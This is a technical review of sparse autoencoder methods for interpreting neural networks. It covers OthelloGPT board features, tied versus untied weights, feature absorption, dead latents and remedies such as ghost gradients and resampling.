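On these numbers, the change of layer accounts for about 21 of the 24 extra latents and untying for about three. Three is too few to interpret without knowing how much the count varies between seeds. The rerun found 35 latents under nearly the same conditions, but some were duplicates, and counting each combination of square and state once reduced the total to 29. Huben's 33 may include duplicates too.

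Neither change tested the undertraining objection. Huben listed more data as a next step, but the rerun again used 100,000 games for four epochs. The rerun did show how much the sparsity method matters when the amount of data is fixed. Its author replaced the L1 penalty with several alternatives. The number of distinct square-and-state pairs rose from 29 to 34 with a TopK rule, and to 45 with a variant that shrinks the smaller activations instead of removing them. With no sparsity method, the SAE found one pair. The rerun's author tuned each method by educated guesses and did not present the ranking as strong evidence.

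Huben reported that after both changes improved the SAEs, they still had almost no board features for the ring of squares between the inner ring and the edge.

### Squares or combinations of squares

Huben's copy of OthelloGPT was less accurate than the original, so its features might have been less distinct. A second group had already trained SAEs on the original network at layer 6, with various widths and L1 penalties, and one of its members called the results "extremely similar" to Huben's. That similarity makes it unlikely that the quality of Huben's network explains the low count, although the group had not written up its results, so there are no counts to compare. The group's comments also don't show whether its SAEs had trained for long enough.

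Another reply was that the SAE had not failed, because combinations of squares may be the right features to learn. Huben found one latent that responded when the five squares F2 to F6 all held white discs. An L1 penalty encourages latents like this. Suppose the network represents each of the five discs by a perpendicular direction with strength 1. Five separate latents need a total activation of 5, whereas one latent pointing along the sum needs only $\sqrt{5} \approx 2.24$ for the same reconstruction. The SAE needs a separate latent for every such combination, but the lower penalty can justify this because Othello's rules make long lines of one colour common.

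AUROC mostly misses latents of this kind. The F2-to-F6 latent would be a perfectly reliable sign of a white disc on F2, but it would be silent in most positions that have one. If a latent never activates without the property and activates in a share $r$ of the positions with it, its score is

$$\text{AUROC} = r + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - r) = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{r}{2}$$

A latent has to catch 80% of the cases to score 0.9. One that catches 10% scores 0.55, barely above guessing, no matter how reliable it is.

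Huben accepted that researchers cannot choose a network's concepts, but worried that a network might have one set of concepts that people understand and another that they don't, and that an SAE could return many interpretable latents while missing the set people understand. The combination theory predicts that several latents together should reveal the state of a square even when no single one does. Huben agreed that this theory was plausible and needed testing.

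Karvonen and colleagues tested this on the original OthelloGPT, training more than 500 SAEs on it. According to Karvonen's blog post *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders with Board Game Models*, each SAE saw 300 million tokens, about 14 times as many training examples as Huben's. The post cites the figure of 33 and explains why the team stopped looking for one latent per square. Chess experts remember realistic positions much better than random ones, which suggests that they store patterns of pieces, and a network might do the same.

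The two scores, coverage and board reconstruction, are both based on F1, which combines precision (how often the property is present when the latent is active) with recall (how often the latent is active when the property is present). Coverage is the average F1 of the best latent for each property. Board reconstruction keeps every latent that has at least 95% precision for some square, rebuilds the whole board from the active ones and scores the result. The table gives the best values at layer 6.

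| Method | Coverage | Board reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| SAE on a network with random weights | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| SAE on OthelloGPT | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probe | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The combination theory passes this test. Together, the latents capture nearly all of the board, and the random network shows that a large dictionary doesn't achieve this by chance. Nobody calculated board reconstruction for Huben's SAE, so it is unclear how much of the board it actually missed.

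But the coverage figure needs correcting. Cao, Hindupur and Ba reused the scoring code and noticed that it ignores empty squares but still divides by all 192 properties. Only the other 128 can contribute, so no SAE can score above 0.667. They left their own scores uncorrected to keep them comparable with the 2024 results, which implies that those results have the same ceiling. If so, 0.52 corresponds to an average of 0.78 over the 128 properties, which closes more than half of the gap to the probe. The probe's 0.99 is above the ceiling, so it must come from a different calculation. Good latents for single squares would then be more common in these SAEs than the table suggests.

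### Board-game SAEs in 2025 and 2026

Du, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *How GPT Learns Layer by Layer*, trained SAEs on every layer of their own OthelloGPT. For disc colour, they took up to 50 of the best latents from each of ten seeds, counted how often each square appeared, and presented the combined map as evidence that the features are robust. A combined map can't show that, because it could look the same whether every seed found the same squares or each found different ones. They also reported latents for stable discs, which can no longer change colour. These latents varied between the two runs they compared, and Du, Hong and colleagues acknowledge that the latents may instead respond to simpler things such as edges and corners.

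The effect of depth has held up better. In *Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Zhang (2026) trained JumpReLU SAEs with 8,192 latents on a six-layer network for 6×6 Othello. For each latent, Zhang fitted a decision tree that uses about 700 facts about the game to predict whether the latent is active. The share of latents that a tree predicted almost perfectly (F1 above 0.99) fell from 35.8% in the first layer to 6.8% in the last. Many of the simplest rules had the form "this square has not been played", the property that Huben's nine latents detected.

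Zhang argues that undertraining can't explain the latents that remain unclear, because the network's legal-move accuracy stays within 0.33 percentage points of the original 99.62% when the SAEs replace its activations. Huben skipped this functional check, but passing it doesn't rule out undertraining. Zhang trained the SAEs to preserve the network's predictions, so good predictions show functional convergence, but the latents might still change with more training. The last layer is the most doubtful because an average of 256 latents are active there in a space of 128 dimensions, the same excess of active latents over dimensions as in Plascencia's experiments.

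The type of SAE also makes a large difference. Cao, Hindupur and Ba compared eight types on the original OthelloGPT, each with 8,192 latents. With default settings, the SAEs' L0 ranged from 32.5 to 1,808, too widely for a meaningful comparison, so they chose versions with an L0 between 184 and 260. Board reconstruction still ranged from 0.464 to 0.938. The type of SAE may not account for the whole range, because five of the eight SAEs came from Karvonen and colleagues, while the other three were new and had differently scaled inputs.

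They then used the SAEs to detect illegal moves by measuring how far the activations shift from one move to the next. The raw activations gave an AUROC of 0.68. The best SAE reached about 0.75, but only some of the eight types beat the raw activations. The researchers chose the best SAE on the same 500 games they used to score it, so the improvement may be slightly smaller on new games.

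## Tying the encoder to the decoder

The readers who blamed tied weights for the weak OthelloGPT results were taking one side of a disagreement that began in autumn 2023. Two teams published similar studies of SAEs on language models within weeks of each other, but only one of them tied the weights.

### The split in 2023

Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) tied the weights in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. Huben co-wrote the paper, which probably explains why his OthelloGPT SAE began with the same design. The team expected the direction that detects a feature to be the same as, or very close to, the direction that defines it. Tying also halves the memory an SAE needs and removes the need to choose which of the two directions to interpret. It did not hurt performance on the residual stream, the running vector that every layer of a transformer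 reads and adds to, but the team saw some loss on activations from the MLP layers, the blocks of neurons that alternate with attention.

Bricken and colleagues worked on MLP activations and left the weights untied. In their trained SAEs, latents with similar decoder directions had less similar encoder directions. Their example is a group of three latents for different kinds of base64 text, which encodes binary data as letters and digits. All three add nearly the same direction to the reconstruction, but the differences between their encoder directions help each one stay inactive on the others' text. Bricken and colleagues offered this as intuition and anecdotal evidence, without a controlled comparison of tied and untied runs.

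Comparing the two teams' SAEs can't settle the matter either, because the teams also differed in their language models, bias terms and treatment of dead latents, as Huben pointed out in *Comparing Anthropic’s Dictionary Learning to Ours*. One team trained on 10 million tokens and the other on 8 billion.

In the comments on that post, Ewart defended untied weights, although his own paper had tied them. He argued that an untied encoder can reduce noise when the directions of features A and B overlap, because the latent for A can take the activation along A's direction and subtract some of the activation along B's. Huben thought tying made deletion experiments easier to interpret, because a tied latent should have zero activation after a researcher subtracts its contribution from the activation vector and runs the encoder again. He would have liked to choose whichever design gave more interpretable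 latents, but he thought the available metrics were too coarse to decide.

### Two overlapping features

A small example shows what Ewart's subtraction achieves. Suppose a network represents features A and B by the unit vectors $a = (1, 0)$ and $b = (0.6, 0.8)$, which have cosine similarity 0.6. When only B is present, at strength 1, the activation vector is $b$. A tied latent for A computes $a \cdot b = 0.6$, so it is active even though A is absent. The latent for B has the correct value, 1, and together the two latents reconstruct $b + 0.6a = (1.2, 0.8)$ instead of $(0.6, 0.8)$.

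Raising the latent's threshold doesn't solve this. A threshold of 0.6 would remove the false response, but if the SAE subtracts the threshold, as a ReLU with a negative bias does, the true response to A also falls from 1 to 0.4. And if B appears at strength 2, the latent for A activates again.

An untied encoder can use a direction $e$ that responds to A and ignores B:

$$e \cdot a = 1, \qquad e \cdot b = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad e = \frac{a - 0.6\,b}{0.64} = (1, -0.75)$$

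With a matching encoder for B, the reconstruction is exact at any strength, whether the features occur together or separately. However, the encoder no longer points in the same direction as the decoder. Since $e$ has length 1.25, its cosine similarity with $a$ is $1/1.25 = 0.8$, an angle of about 37 degrees.

For two features with cosine similarity $c$, the encoder-decoder cosine of such a detector is $\sqrt{1 - c^2}$. Small overlaps add up. If feature A had a cosine similarity of 0.1 with each of 75 features that were perpendicular to one another, cancelling all of those overlaps would lower the encoder-decoder cosine to 0.5. In a network with more features than dimensions, no encoder can cancel every overlap, so training produces a compromise.

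### Measured cosines

Real SAEs have encoder-decoder cosines well below 1. In a replication that appears alongside Bricken and colleagues' paper, Neel Nanda trained an untied SAE on the MLP layer of another one-layer language model and found a median cosine of 0.5. He concluded that the encoder detects a feature with little interference while the decoder approximates the feature's true direction, and that researchers should not tie the two.

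In *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024) found a mean cosine of 0.57 between encoder and decoder directions in a TopK SAE with 9,216 latents. They had trained it on embeddings of computer science abstracts, each of which is a vector summarising a whole abstract. The encoder directions started out parallel to the decoder directions, so the gap can't be left over from a random start. Latents with a close neighbour in the dictionary tended to have slightly lower cosines, as the example above predicts. These researchers too took this as support for untied weights.

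Later measurements vary widely. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) reports a mean of about 0.8 across the layers of Google's Gemma-2-9B, using the public Gemma Scope SAEs, but only about 0.55 in some early layers. For the Llama Scope SAEs on Llama-3.1-8B, the mean is well below the Gemma figures at every depth. Anthropic has kept the two matrices separate, including in its later training recipe by Conerly, Cunningham and colleagues, even though Cunningham had led the tied-weights paper.

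These cosines show that training moves the encoder away from the decoder when the two aren't tied. They don't show that the resulting latents are better, because training only reduces the loss, and a lower loss can come from a worse description of the network.

### Feature absorption

*A is for Absorption* (2024) describes how this happens. Some specific features occur only together with a more general one. The word "short", for example, always starts with S. An SAE can activate fewer latents by adding the "starts with S" direction to its latent for "short" and leaving the general latent off for that word. The general latent then looks like a detector for words that start with S, but with unexplained exceptions.

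Let the general feature have direction $p$ and the specific one direction $c$, perpendicular to each other and both of length 1. The network then produces only two kinds of input, $p$ and $p + c$. A correct dictionary has one latent for $p$ and one for $c$. An SAE with absorption has these latents instead:

- The general latent detects along $p - c$ and adds $p$.
- The specific latent detects along $c$ and adds $p + c$.

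On the input $p + c$, the general latent computes $(p - c)\cdot(p + c) = 0$ and does not activate. The table gives the activations of the general and specific latents, with decoder directions scaled to length 1.

| Input | Correct dictionary | Dictionary with absorption |
|---|---|---|
| $p$ | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| $p + c$ | 1 and 1 | 0 and 1.41 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct both inputs exactly. The one with absorption has fewer active latents and a smaller L1 penalty, so its loss is lower. Longer training won't remove the absorption, and comparing seeds could miss it, because the loss favors it in every run. The faulty SAE would even look better on a plot of sparsity against reconstruction.

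The study confirmed the effect in a toy model with four features and an SAE with four latents, trained on 100 million activations. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one feature occurred only with another, the encoder and decoder of the two matching latents changed as described above. The general feature was present in 25% of inputs and the specific one in 5%, so the general latent missed a fifth of the inputs containing its feature. In a variant, the specific feature appeared on its own 5% of the time. Absorption was then slight at a low L1 penalty and strong when the penalty was four times as high.

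The same researchers found that tied weights prevented absorption in this toy model. A tied latent adds the same direction it detects. The general latent would have to point along $p - c$ to be inactive on $p + c$, and it would then add an unwanted $-c$ whenever it was active. The other latent, pointing along $p + c$, could correct this only by being active on every input that contains $p$. The total activation would be 1.41 on both $p$ alone and $p + c$, compared with 1 and 2 for the correct dictionary. Since $p$ occurred alone four times out of five, the correct dictionary averages 1.2 and has the lower penalty.

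This arithmetic also suggests that if the specific feature accompanied the general one more than about 41% of the time, the mixed pair would have the lower penalty even with tied weights. The researchers found that tying still worked with ten features in nine dimensions, where every feature overlapped slightly with the others, but the reconstruction was no longer exact.

Tying doesn't stop a latent from mixing features when an SAE has too few latents. *Feature Hedging* (2025) examines a tied SAE with one latent for two features, a general one with direction $p$ and a specific one with direction $c$. The reconstruction loss has a single minimum, at a direction between $p$ and $p + c$. If the specific feature is present in half of the general one's occurrences and the SAE has no biases, this direction is about 32 degrees from $p$.

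### Why the cosine is ambiguous

The table compares the latents from these examples. It lists both the cosine and the inner product of the encoder and decoder. The inner product also depends on their lengths.

| Latent | Accurate? | Cosine | Inner product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature A, with the overlap from B cancelled | yes | 0.80 | 1 |
| General latent after absorption | no | 0.71 | 1 |
| Specific latent after absorption | no | 0.71 | 1 |
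| Single latent for two features | no | 1.00 | 1 |

No cutoff on the cosine separates the accurate latent from the rest. If A and B had a cosine similarity of 0.71 instead of 0.6, the accurate latent would score 0.71, the same as the two latents with absorption. Nanda's median of 0.5 is therefore compatible with good detectors, widespread absorption or a mixture.

Looking at individual inputs is more informative. A researcher can collect inputs whose activation vectors point strongly along a latent's decoder direction even though the latent is inactive. In the overlap example, the latent should be inactive because feature A is absent from these inputs, but after absorption the general feature is present and the latent fails to activate. Telling these cases apart requires an independent way to recognise the feature, which is easy for the first letter of a word and hard for something like deception.

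Decoder directions alone can also mislead. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) count latents as redundant if their decoder directions are nearly identical. Across hundreds of SAEs, the latents that contributed most to the total activation were more redundant and less interpretable. But two latents in an untied SAE can add the same direction and respond to different text, as the base64 latents do.

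### Fixing the inner product

Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Aligned Training*, proposed a constraint weaker than tying. They require the inner product of each latent's encoder direction $e_i$ and decoder direction $d_i$ to equal 1, but leave the angle between them free. The reason for choosing 1 is clearest when one latent has to rebuild a vector $x$ alone, without biases. Then $x = z\,d_i$ with $z = e_i \cdot x$, so $z = z\,(e_i \cdot d_i)$ and the inner product must be 1. To enforce this, they train an unconstrained vector $A_i$ and compute the encoder from it:

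$$e_i = A_i + \frac{1 - A_i \cdot d_i}{\|d_i\|^2}\; d_i$$

In existing SAEs for Pythia, Llama and Gemma models, the inner products formed two clusters, and many latents scored near zero. In a Pythia SAE, latents with higher scores were more likely to have a close match in a larger SAE (a correlation of 0.65). The correlation with automated interpretability scores was weaker, at 0.32.

They then trained SAEs on 50 million tokens, using layer 8 of Pythia 160M and layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. The dictionaries had roughly 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 latents. They compared full tying only at the middle size, and only on reconstruction and dead latents.

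| Design | Dead latents | Reconstruction | Agreement between seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untied | about 20% (ReLU, smallest dictionary) | baseline | baseline |
| Inner product fixed at 1 | near zero | better | better |
| Fully tied | fewer than untied | worse | not reported |

The worse reconstruction with full tying fits the overlap example, in which a tied latent could not cancel interference. The gains from aligned training seem to last beyond early training. On Gemma, with the largest dictionary and ten times as many tokens, aligned SAEs still reconstructed better than both the untied baseline and a set of public benchmark SAEs. But 500 million tokens is only a sixteenth of what Bricken and colleagues used.

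The stability result needs more caution. Brzozowski and Chung matched each latent to its nearest neighbour in a second run with a different seed and averaged the cosine similarities. Aligned SAEs scored higher throughout training, and the gap widened. But they define the average over all latents, including dead ones. Dead latents learn almost nothing and are unlikely to match between seeds, so having fewer of them could raise the average even if the active latents were no more stable. Averaging over only the active latents would show whether those are more stable.

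Aligned training doesn't rule out absorption either. Both latents with absorption in the earlier table have an inner product of exactly 1, so they satisfy the constraint. Brzozowski and Chung did not test for absorption. In a related test, they trained a classifier on data where, for example, gender predicts profession, and then deleted the latents for gender. Aligned SAEs removed the unwanted link better on Pythia at every sparsity level, but on Gemma only when more than about 110 latents were active per input.

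### Tying only at the start

Another option is to initialize the decoder as the transpose of the encoder and then let the two diverge during training. This is common in current work. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026), for example, describes SAEs initialized this way, with the decoder columns scaled to length 1.

In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) tested how tied initialization interacts with an L2 weight penalty. The penalty adds a small constant times the sum of all squared weights to the loss. They first trained SAEs with 1,568 latents on MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits, using three seeds. The table gives the share of all latents that matched a latent in another run with a similarity above 0.7. The last column uses Paulo and Belrose's stricter rule.

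| Initialization | Weight penalty | Decoder match | Encoder and decoder match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untied | none | 3.6% | 0.0% |
| Tied | none | 48.3% | 1.7% |
| Untied | L2 | 7.4% | 4.9% |
| Tied | L2 | 42.9% | 12.5% |

With tied initialization and no weight penalty, almost half of the decoder directions were reproducible, but hardly any latents passed the stricter rule. Comparing only the decoders would have missed most of the disagreement. According to Jedryszek and Crook, the tied runs also fixed the decoder columns at length 1, so the table can't separate the effects of those two choices.

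They then trained TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents on layer 3 of Pythia-70M, using tied initialization in every run. Across three seeds, about 35% of the active latents passed the stricter rule with the penalty and fewer than 2% passed without it, so tied initialization does not produce stable latents by itself.

Much of that increase comes from a smaller denominator. At $k = 40$, 1,699 latents survived the penalty, about a tenth of the dictionary. The number of reproducible latents therefore grew much less than their share did, from about 330 (2% of 16,384) to roughly 600 (35% of 1,699). Jedryszek and Crook suspect that the penalty mainly selects a suitable dictionary size, and that an SAE with about 1,500 latents and no penalty would learn similar ones. They left that comparison to future work.

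The penalty also changed the encoder-decoder cosines. In TopK SAEs it produced a cluster of latents with high cosines alongside many dead ones, while in BatchTopK SAEs it lowered the cosines generally. A low cosine can therefore reflect how the SAE was trained as well as the features.

### Training both ways

We can't tell from any single number whether untied weights have helped or harmed a latent, so the practical check is to train a tied and an untied SAE on the same activations and see which findings appear in both. The two should have the same width and about the same L0. Matching L0 usually requires different L1 penalties, because tied latents also respond to overlapping features. This takes little compute for a small model; one of Brzozowski and Chung's runs takes about 13 minutes on a single GPU.

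The researcher then matches the latent across the two SAEs by decoder direction and compares which inputs activate each version. If the untied latent does not activate on inputs that clearly contain the feature but the tied latent does, absorption is the likely cause. If the tied latent also activates on inputs without the feature, it is probably responding to an overlapping feature. A latent that behaves the same way in both SAEs does not depend on whether the weights are tied, although both versions could still share another fault, such as a dictionary that is too small.

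Huben's work on OthelloGPT included a rough version of this check, which counted board features instead of matched latents. Untying the weights barely changed the count, so his main finding did not depend on tying.

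## Dead latents and Anthropic's cluster of rarely firing features

Tied weights and aligned training both leave fewer latents dead. A dead latent uses memory and computing time without describing anything, and researchers often report the number of dead latents as a basic measure of an SAE's quality. But the count depends on how long they watch for activity, and in 2023 it missed a large group of useless latents that still fired, though rarely. In one replication, these latents had almost identical encoder directions, even in runs with different seeds, which made the shared direction look like a discovery about the network. Anthropic later traced it to how the SAE was trained.

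### How a latent dies

The encoder first gives each latent a score, called the pre-activation:

$$p_i = e_i \cdot (x - b_{dec}) + b_i$$

Here $e_i$ is the latent's encoder direction and $b_i$ is its entry in $b_{enc}$. After ReLU, the activation $z_i$ is 0 unless this score is positive.

Let $r$ be the part of $x$ that the rest of the SAE leaves unexplained, and let the latent's decoder direction $d_i$ have length 1. With an L1 penalty, the part of the loss that depends on this latent, and its slope as $z_i$ grows, are

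$$\|r - z_i d_i\|^2 + \lambda z_i, \qquad \text{slope} = 2z_i - 2\,d_i \cdot r + \lambda$$

Training lowers the activation whenever the slope is positive. If $d_i$ points towards something that the other latents miss, $d_i \cdot r$ is large and the latent stays active. If $d_i \cdot r$ is close to zero, the slope is positive every time the latent is active. Each update then lowers $b_i$ and turns $e_i$ away from the inputs that activate the latent, until $p_i$ is negative on every input.

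After that, the latent's own weights stop changing. Gradient descent adjusts a weight according to how much a small change in it would affect the loss. When $p_i$ is negative, a small change to $e_i$ or $b_i$ leaves $z_i$ at zero, so the gradient is zero. The decoder direction $d_i$ gets no gradient either, even if it would now be useful, because the SAE multiplies it by zero.

In a TopK SAE, a latent can also die with a positive pre-activation. Suppose $k = 2$ and four latents score 5.0, 4.0, 0.8 and −0.3. ReLU zeroes the latent at −0.3. The latent at 0.8 passes ReLU, but TopK zeroes it because two others score higher, and a small change to its weights would not put it in the top two. If this happens on every input, the latent never gets a gradient. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (Simon, Adams and Zou, 2026) calls these two kinds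 of death dead-by-ReLU and dead-by-TopK. A latent can recover from either only if other parts of the SAE change, for example if $b_{dec}$ shifts or competing latents shrink.

Bricken and colleagues found that the number of dead latents depended on the learning rate, the batch size, repetition in the data and the optimizer. The number also rose with more training steps, so a run that stops too early can have fewer dead latents than one that continues to convergence.

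### How the window changes the count

No finite sample can show that a latent never activates. If a latent is active on a share $f$ of tokens, the chance of seeing no activity in $N$ independent tokens is

$$(1-f)^N \approx e^{-fN}$$

The table gives this chance for three rare latents, none of which is completely dead.

| Latent is active on | 1 million tokens | 2 million | 10 million | 100 million |
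|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 token in a million | 37% | 14% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| 1 token in 10 million | 90% | 82% | 37% | under 0.01% |
| 1 token in 100 million | 99% | 98% | 90% | 37% |

Researchers have used all four windows. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) checked for dead latents over a million synthetic samples. One method in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), a series of informal research notes, used 2 million tokens. Gao and colleagues used 10 million, and Bricken and colleagues used about 100 million. The true chances are probably higher than those in the table, because neighbouring tokens come from the same text and a rare latent is likely to fire in bursts.

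Other researchers set a minimum frequency instead. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the example of treating latents as dead if they are active on fewer than one token in 10,000 (0.01%), and says that the threshold should depend on the setting. The threshold has to vary because many of Bricken and colleagues' interpretable latents had frequencies below 0.01%.

Even with a fixed window, dead counts are hard to compare across SAEs of different widths. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) reports on three SAEs trained on Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic production model. Over 10 million tokens, about 2% of latents were dead in the SAE with 1 million latents, 35% in the one with 4 million and 65% in the one with 34 million. In each SAE, fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token. If 300 were active per token and activity were spread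 evenly, each latent would activate about 2,900 times in the window in the narrowest SAE, but only about 90 times in the widest. Real activity is far from even, so some of the 65% may be rare latents that happened not to fire in the window, and a longer window would show how many.

### The ultralow-density cluster

Bricken and colleagues used a more informative check than counting dead latents. They plotted a histogram, on a logarithmic scale, of each latent's density, which is the share of tokens on which it is active. Ideally, each latent would be either meaningful or completely dead.

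Many of the histograms had two peaks instead. In one run, latents near the right-hand peak fired on about one token in 100,000, and those near the left-hand peak on about one in 10 million. Anecdotally, almost all of the latents in the right-hand group were interpretable, and almost none in the left-hand group were. The researchers named the left-hand group the ultralow density cluster. In their very wide SAEs, it contained most of the latents.

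A latent near the left-hand peak would nearly always activate at least once in the 100-million-vector window that Bricken and colleagues used, so they didn't count it as dead. They described these latents as de facto dead, and more of them died completely with longer training. They already suspected that the cluster was an artifact of SAE training, but they didn't know what caused it.

The rarely firing cluster and the denser latents overlapped in runs with many latents and a strong L1 penalty. Bricken and colleagues could still separate them by also plotting each latent's encoder bias and the inner product of its encoder and decoder directions. A reader commenting on a replication pointed out that the inner products were close to 1 for the denser latents and spread around zero for those in the cluster. Aligned training later enforced an inner product of 1 for every latent.

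### A direction that reappeared across seeds

That replication was Neel Nanda's *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic’s Dictionary Learning Paper*, which also measured encoder-decoder cosines. His SAE had 16,384 latents and trained on 2 billion tokens of activations from an MLP layer with 2,048 neurons. None of the latents was dead, but about 60% were active on fewer than one token in 10,000. Removing this group lowered the score for how well the SAE could stand in for the MLP layer only from 92% to 91%.

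The rare latents had nearly the same encoder direction. Of these latents, 97.5% had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the group's average encoder direction, and one input activated 95% of the group. Their decoder directions, however, looked random. A second SAE with a different seed developed a similar group, and the average encoder directions of the two groups had a cosine similarity of 0.96.

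Nanda took the agreement between seeds as a sign that the direction was "a true thing about the model and not just an autoencoder artifact". This was reasonable, since researchers often repeat a run with another seed to rule out accidents of training. But he couldn't work out what the direction meant. The texts that activated it most showed little pattern, and it did not match the average MLP activation or stand out in the model's vocabulary.

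He then trained an SAE whose weights had to stay perpendicular to the shared direction, and a new group of rare latents formed around a different direction. This counted against his interpretation, because a real feature of the network should not have an equally good replacement.

A commenter suggested that these latents were dying. If training makes useless latents as inactive as possible, it should turn all of them towards whichever direction keeps nearly all the data on the negative side. There could be more than one such direction, which would explain the replacement. The commenter also expected the latents to become steadily rarer, but more and more slowly, because a latent's weights change only when it is active. In Nanda's training log, however, the rare latents became more frequent from about 1.6 billion tokens onwards and rose above his threshold for resetting them, one token in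 100,000. A bug in his code also let the lengths of the decoder directions drift, and he warned that this might have affected his other results.

### The pre-encoder bias

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (February 2024) proposed an explanation for the rare latents. They put almost all of their encoder weight on a few neurons that are only weakly active on any text. Other latents put similar weight on these neurons but also have large weights on other neurons.

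The SAE's design explains why the weights line up. Bricken and colleagues' SAE subtracts $b_{dec}$ from the activations before encoding them, a step they call the pre-encoder bias. If neuron $j$ is almost silent, $x_j$ is close to zero and the encoder receives about $-b_j$ from it on every token, where $b_j$ is that neuron's entry in $b_{dec}$. Now suppose a latent is active where it doesn't help, so that the slope $g$ of the loss is positive. With learning rate $\eta$, plain gradient descent changes the latent's weight on neuron $j$ by

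$$\Delta e_j = -\eta\, g\,(x_j - b_j) \approx \eta\, g\, b_j$$

That extra weight multiplies an input of about $-b_j$, so it lowers the pre-activation by about $\eta\, g\, b_j^2$ on every token, as a more negative bias would. Every failing latent receives updates in the same proportions, set by $b_{dec}$, while its weights on the other neurons shrink towards zero. The encoder directions therefore converge, but nothing makes the decoder directions do the same.

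The same reasoning explains why the two seeds agreed. Both of Nanda's runs used activations from the same network, so their values of $b_{dec}$ were probably similar, and useless latents in both would have moved the same way. A new seed changes the random starting weights but keeps the bias term and the L1 penalty, which together produced the pattern. Anthropic concluded that the cluster was a case of a familiar problem, in which the penalty kills latents before they learn a useful direction.

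Anthropic called this a potential explanation and confirmed some of its implications on larger models. The explanation fits less well with Nanda's earlier report that the shared direction in his SAE was not concentrated in a few neurons.

Stricter latent matching would have revealed the artifact. Comparing encoder directions alone would count nearly all of these latents as reproducible, but Paulo and Belrose's rule would exclude them because it also requires the decoder directions to match.

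### Ghost gradients and a helpful bug

Bricken and colleagues had revived dead latents by resetting their weights from time to time, which they call resampling. By January 2024, Anthropic had found that more than half of the latents could still die in very large SAEs, and introduced a replacement called ghost gradients. It adds a term to the loss at every training step:

1. Run the SAE normally and record the residual, $x - \hat{x}$.
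2. Run it again using only the latents that have been silent for 2 million tokens, with the exponential function in place of ReLU.
3. Scale the output of these latents to half the length of the residual.
4. Measure the squared distance between this output and the residual, scale it to the size of the normal reconstruction loss and add it to the total.

The exponential is positive and rising everywhere, so even a latent with a negative pre-activation gets a gradient. The extra term turns the latent's decoder direction towards whatever the SAE reconstructs badly and tends to raise its pre-activation. Anthropic reported SAEs with very few dead latents, often none. These SAEs performed at least as well as resampled SAEs with the same number of live latents, but the method roughly doubled the compute needed.

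A month later, Anthropic disclosed a bug that had marked every latent as dead at the start of training, so the extra term initially applied to all of them. Removing the bug made the training loss worse. The researchers also reported that ghost gradients were a big improvement on one-layer models but made little difference in first experiments on larger ones, and that they did not understand well when or why the method helped.

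By then, other researchers were using ghost gradients. *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*, which released a set of public SAEs in February 2024, lists them among the methods that helped most. In March, Anthropic wrote that several earlier interventions no longer gave meaningful improvements after other changes to its training process, including bug fixes. It added notes to the January and February posts saying that its views on ghost gradients had changed.

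Senthooran Rajamanoharan described Google DeepMind's own test of ghost gradients in *Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team*. Ghost gradients kept latents alive and worked better than no remedy, but they typically gave worse reconstruction than resampling at the same sparsity, a weakness that the low number of dead latents had hidden.

Rajamanoharan traced the problem to the size of the updates. The gradient that each dead latent receives is inversely proportional to the number of dead latents, $n_{dead}$. If 8,000 latents are dead, each gets a modest update, but if only one is dead, its update is about 8,000 times as large. He multiplied the extra term by the dead fraction, $n_{dead}/n$, where $n$ is the total number of latents. Each dead latent's update is then proportional to

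$$\frac{n_{dead}}{n} \times \frac{1}{n_{dead}} = \frac{1}{n}$$

and no longer depends on how many others are dead. The corrected version was about as good as resampling on models from one layer up to Pythia-2.8B.

This also suggests why Anthropic's bug helped. Marking all $n$ latents as dead makes each update proportional to $1/n$, as the correction does. Google DeepMind confirmed that treating every latent as dead at the start improved the original method but did nothing for the corrected one. The bug had partly cancelled a flaw in the method, so the better loss was not evidence that live latents needed reviving.

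Here too, the dead-latent window made some training runs diverge, because latents marked as dead occasionally had large pre-activations, which the exponential made enormous. Capping the exponential at 1 stopped the divergence. Google DeepMind kept resampling as its default.

### Reviving latents or keeping them alive

Remedies differ mainly in how they get a useful signal to a latent that has no gradient of its own.

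Resampling replaces a dead latent's weights. Bricken and colleagues did this at steps 25,000, 50,000, 75,000 and 100,000 of a million-step run. For each latent that had not fired for 12,500 steps, they picked an input at random, favouring those the SAE reconstructed badly. They set the latent's encoder and decoder to point towards that input, and made the encoder weights small so that the latent would disturb the others as little as possible. Resampling still caused sudden jumps in the loss, and doing it too often made training diverge. Latents that died during the last 900,000 steps were not resampled.

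Gao and colleagues' auxiliary loss, AuxK, works continuously, like ghost gradients. At each step it trains the dead latents with the highest pre-activations to reconstruct the SAE's remaining error. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's version reduces this loss when few latents are dead, which avoids the oversized updates that Rajamanoharan found. According to Zhang and Wang, OpenAI's SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4 ended with only 7% of them dead, whereas up to 90% can die when no remedy is used.

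But AuxK needs time to revive dead latents. *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (2025) applied TopK SAEs with this loss to a weather-forecasting network. The sparser SAEs took much longer to revive their dead latents, and some runs ended before the number of live latents had levelled off. Adding latents to the sparser SAEs did not measurably change the reconstruction loss, possibly because many of the extra latents were still dead. An SAE with many latents can therefore behave like a smaller one if training stops too soon.

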